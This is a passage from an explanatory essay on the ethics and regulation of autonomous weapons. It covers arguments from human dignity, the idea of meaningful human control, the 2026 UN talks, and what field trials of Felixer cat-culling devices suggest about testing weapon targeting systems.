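The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that taking a human life requires someone to weigh the reasons for and against it and to understand what that life is worth. A program can match a person to a profile, but it can't do either of these things. He therefore considers killing by such a program arbitrary, even when the target is lawful. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to UN News' *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant* (2025).

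Critics reply that an artillery shell is not aware of its victims either, and that a frightened or vengeful soldier may treat people worse than a machine would. This weakens the claim that killing by machine is uniquely degrading. But a gunner can refuse to fire, and an autonomous weapon removes that possibility at the moment of the attack.

Whether the argument covers animals depends on what gives a being dignity. If dignity comes from the ability to reason and to demand reasons from others, the argument doesn't cover cats. It does cover them if every creature that can feel has a dignity that forbids killing it for the benefit of others, but then a ranger who shoots cats also wrongs them, and using a machine instead adds little to that wrong.

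A weaker idea of dignity fits pest control better. Swiss law protects the dignity of animals but allows people to harm them if a weightier interest justifies it. On that view, an automated programme needs a good reason and has to limit suffering, but a person does not have to make the decision to kill each cat.

Existing proposals to restrict autonomous weapons usually focus on preventing them from targeting people. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, but not to select humans as targets. New Zealand was one of seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations before the UN conference in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Its own conservation agencies support automatic traps. These positions are consistent if the objection to the weapons is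 that they kill people.

### Meaningful human control for a month

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It means people must have real control over the use of force, and pressing a start button is not enough. Governments have never agreed on an exact definition, and the 2026 talks mostly referred to human judgement and control. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, listed one side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

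GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group, describes control partly as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A Felixer that a ranger arms and leaves alone for a month has a defined target and a fixed position, and its ten cartridges allow at most ten shots. The duration is the weak point, because during that month a farmer may move lambs into the paddock, or staff may smooth the track in front of the sensors, as happened before a desert Felixer fired at a bilby.

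The ranger can still predict the result fairly well. At the LiDAR models' error rate in the desert trial, one device would fire wrongly about once in every 14 months of operation. The ranger therefore has considerable control over how many animals die and of what kind, but none over whether a particular animal dies.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* maintains that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control while the system is in use. An unattended Felixer fails that standard, however well the ranger prepared the site. It might meet the looser standard that Turkey favoured at the UN talks, where its delegate said that the text should not require constant, direct control in every phase.

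The stricter standard seems right for weapons that could kill civilians, because the surroundings can change within minutes and a mistake is grave. Control over the rule may be enough inside a fenced reserve with no pets, but a month is still too long to leave the device unchecked. If the ranger had to look at the photographs and rearm the device every week, a change in the paddock could go unnoticed for at most seven days.

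### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text, and the final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability. At a preparatory meeting later that month, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said the result was well below its expectations, and Russia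 said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

In October, 163 countries supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the members compromised by giving experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

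Even a binding treaty would probably not cover a Felixer, because the September text deals only with the laws of war and so leaves out pest control.

### What can wildlife trials teach about weapons?

The ICRC (2019) has drawn lessons about controlling weapons from experience with civilian autonomous systems. Wildlife devices are a particularly useful example because they select and kill targets on their own and researchers have published the devices' errors.

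Armies could copy the photo-only period by running a weapon's targeting program in a real setting with the weapon disconnected, recording everything it would have attacked, and having people label the recordings without seeing the program's answers. According to a summary of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the directive already requires a weapon to perform well "under realistic conditions". That requirement should be demanding, because in the Felixer trials a rock in front of a sensor or a camera placed too close was enough to change the results.

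Weapons tests should also report errors separately for each kind of person or object. A low overall error rate would have hidden the Felixer's errors with Tasmanian devils, and a weapon's overall rate could hide frequent mistakes with farmers carrying tools. Testers should not assume that an unarmed trial predicts armed performance, because Felixers in the jarrah forest recognised a larger share of passing cats when unarmed than when armed.

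But a field trial can't easily show that a weapon is safe enough. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 civilians, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a mistake. The desert Felixers took 30 months to record just over half that many non-target passes. Each new war would also be a new site, with different clothes, vehicles and streets.

Testers may not be able to label an autonomous weapon's recordings correctly. An ecologist can identify a wallaby from a photograph, but nobody may know whether a man with a rifle recorded in a real town was a fighter, a guard or a hunter. Testers can solve this problem by staging an exercise with actors, whose roles are known, but actors have much less reason than real fighters to deceive the weapon.
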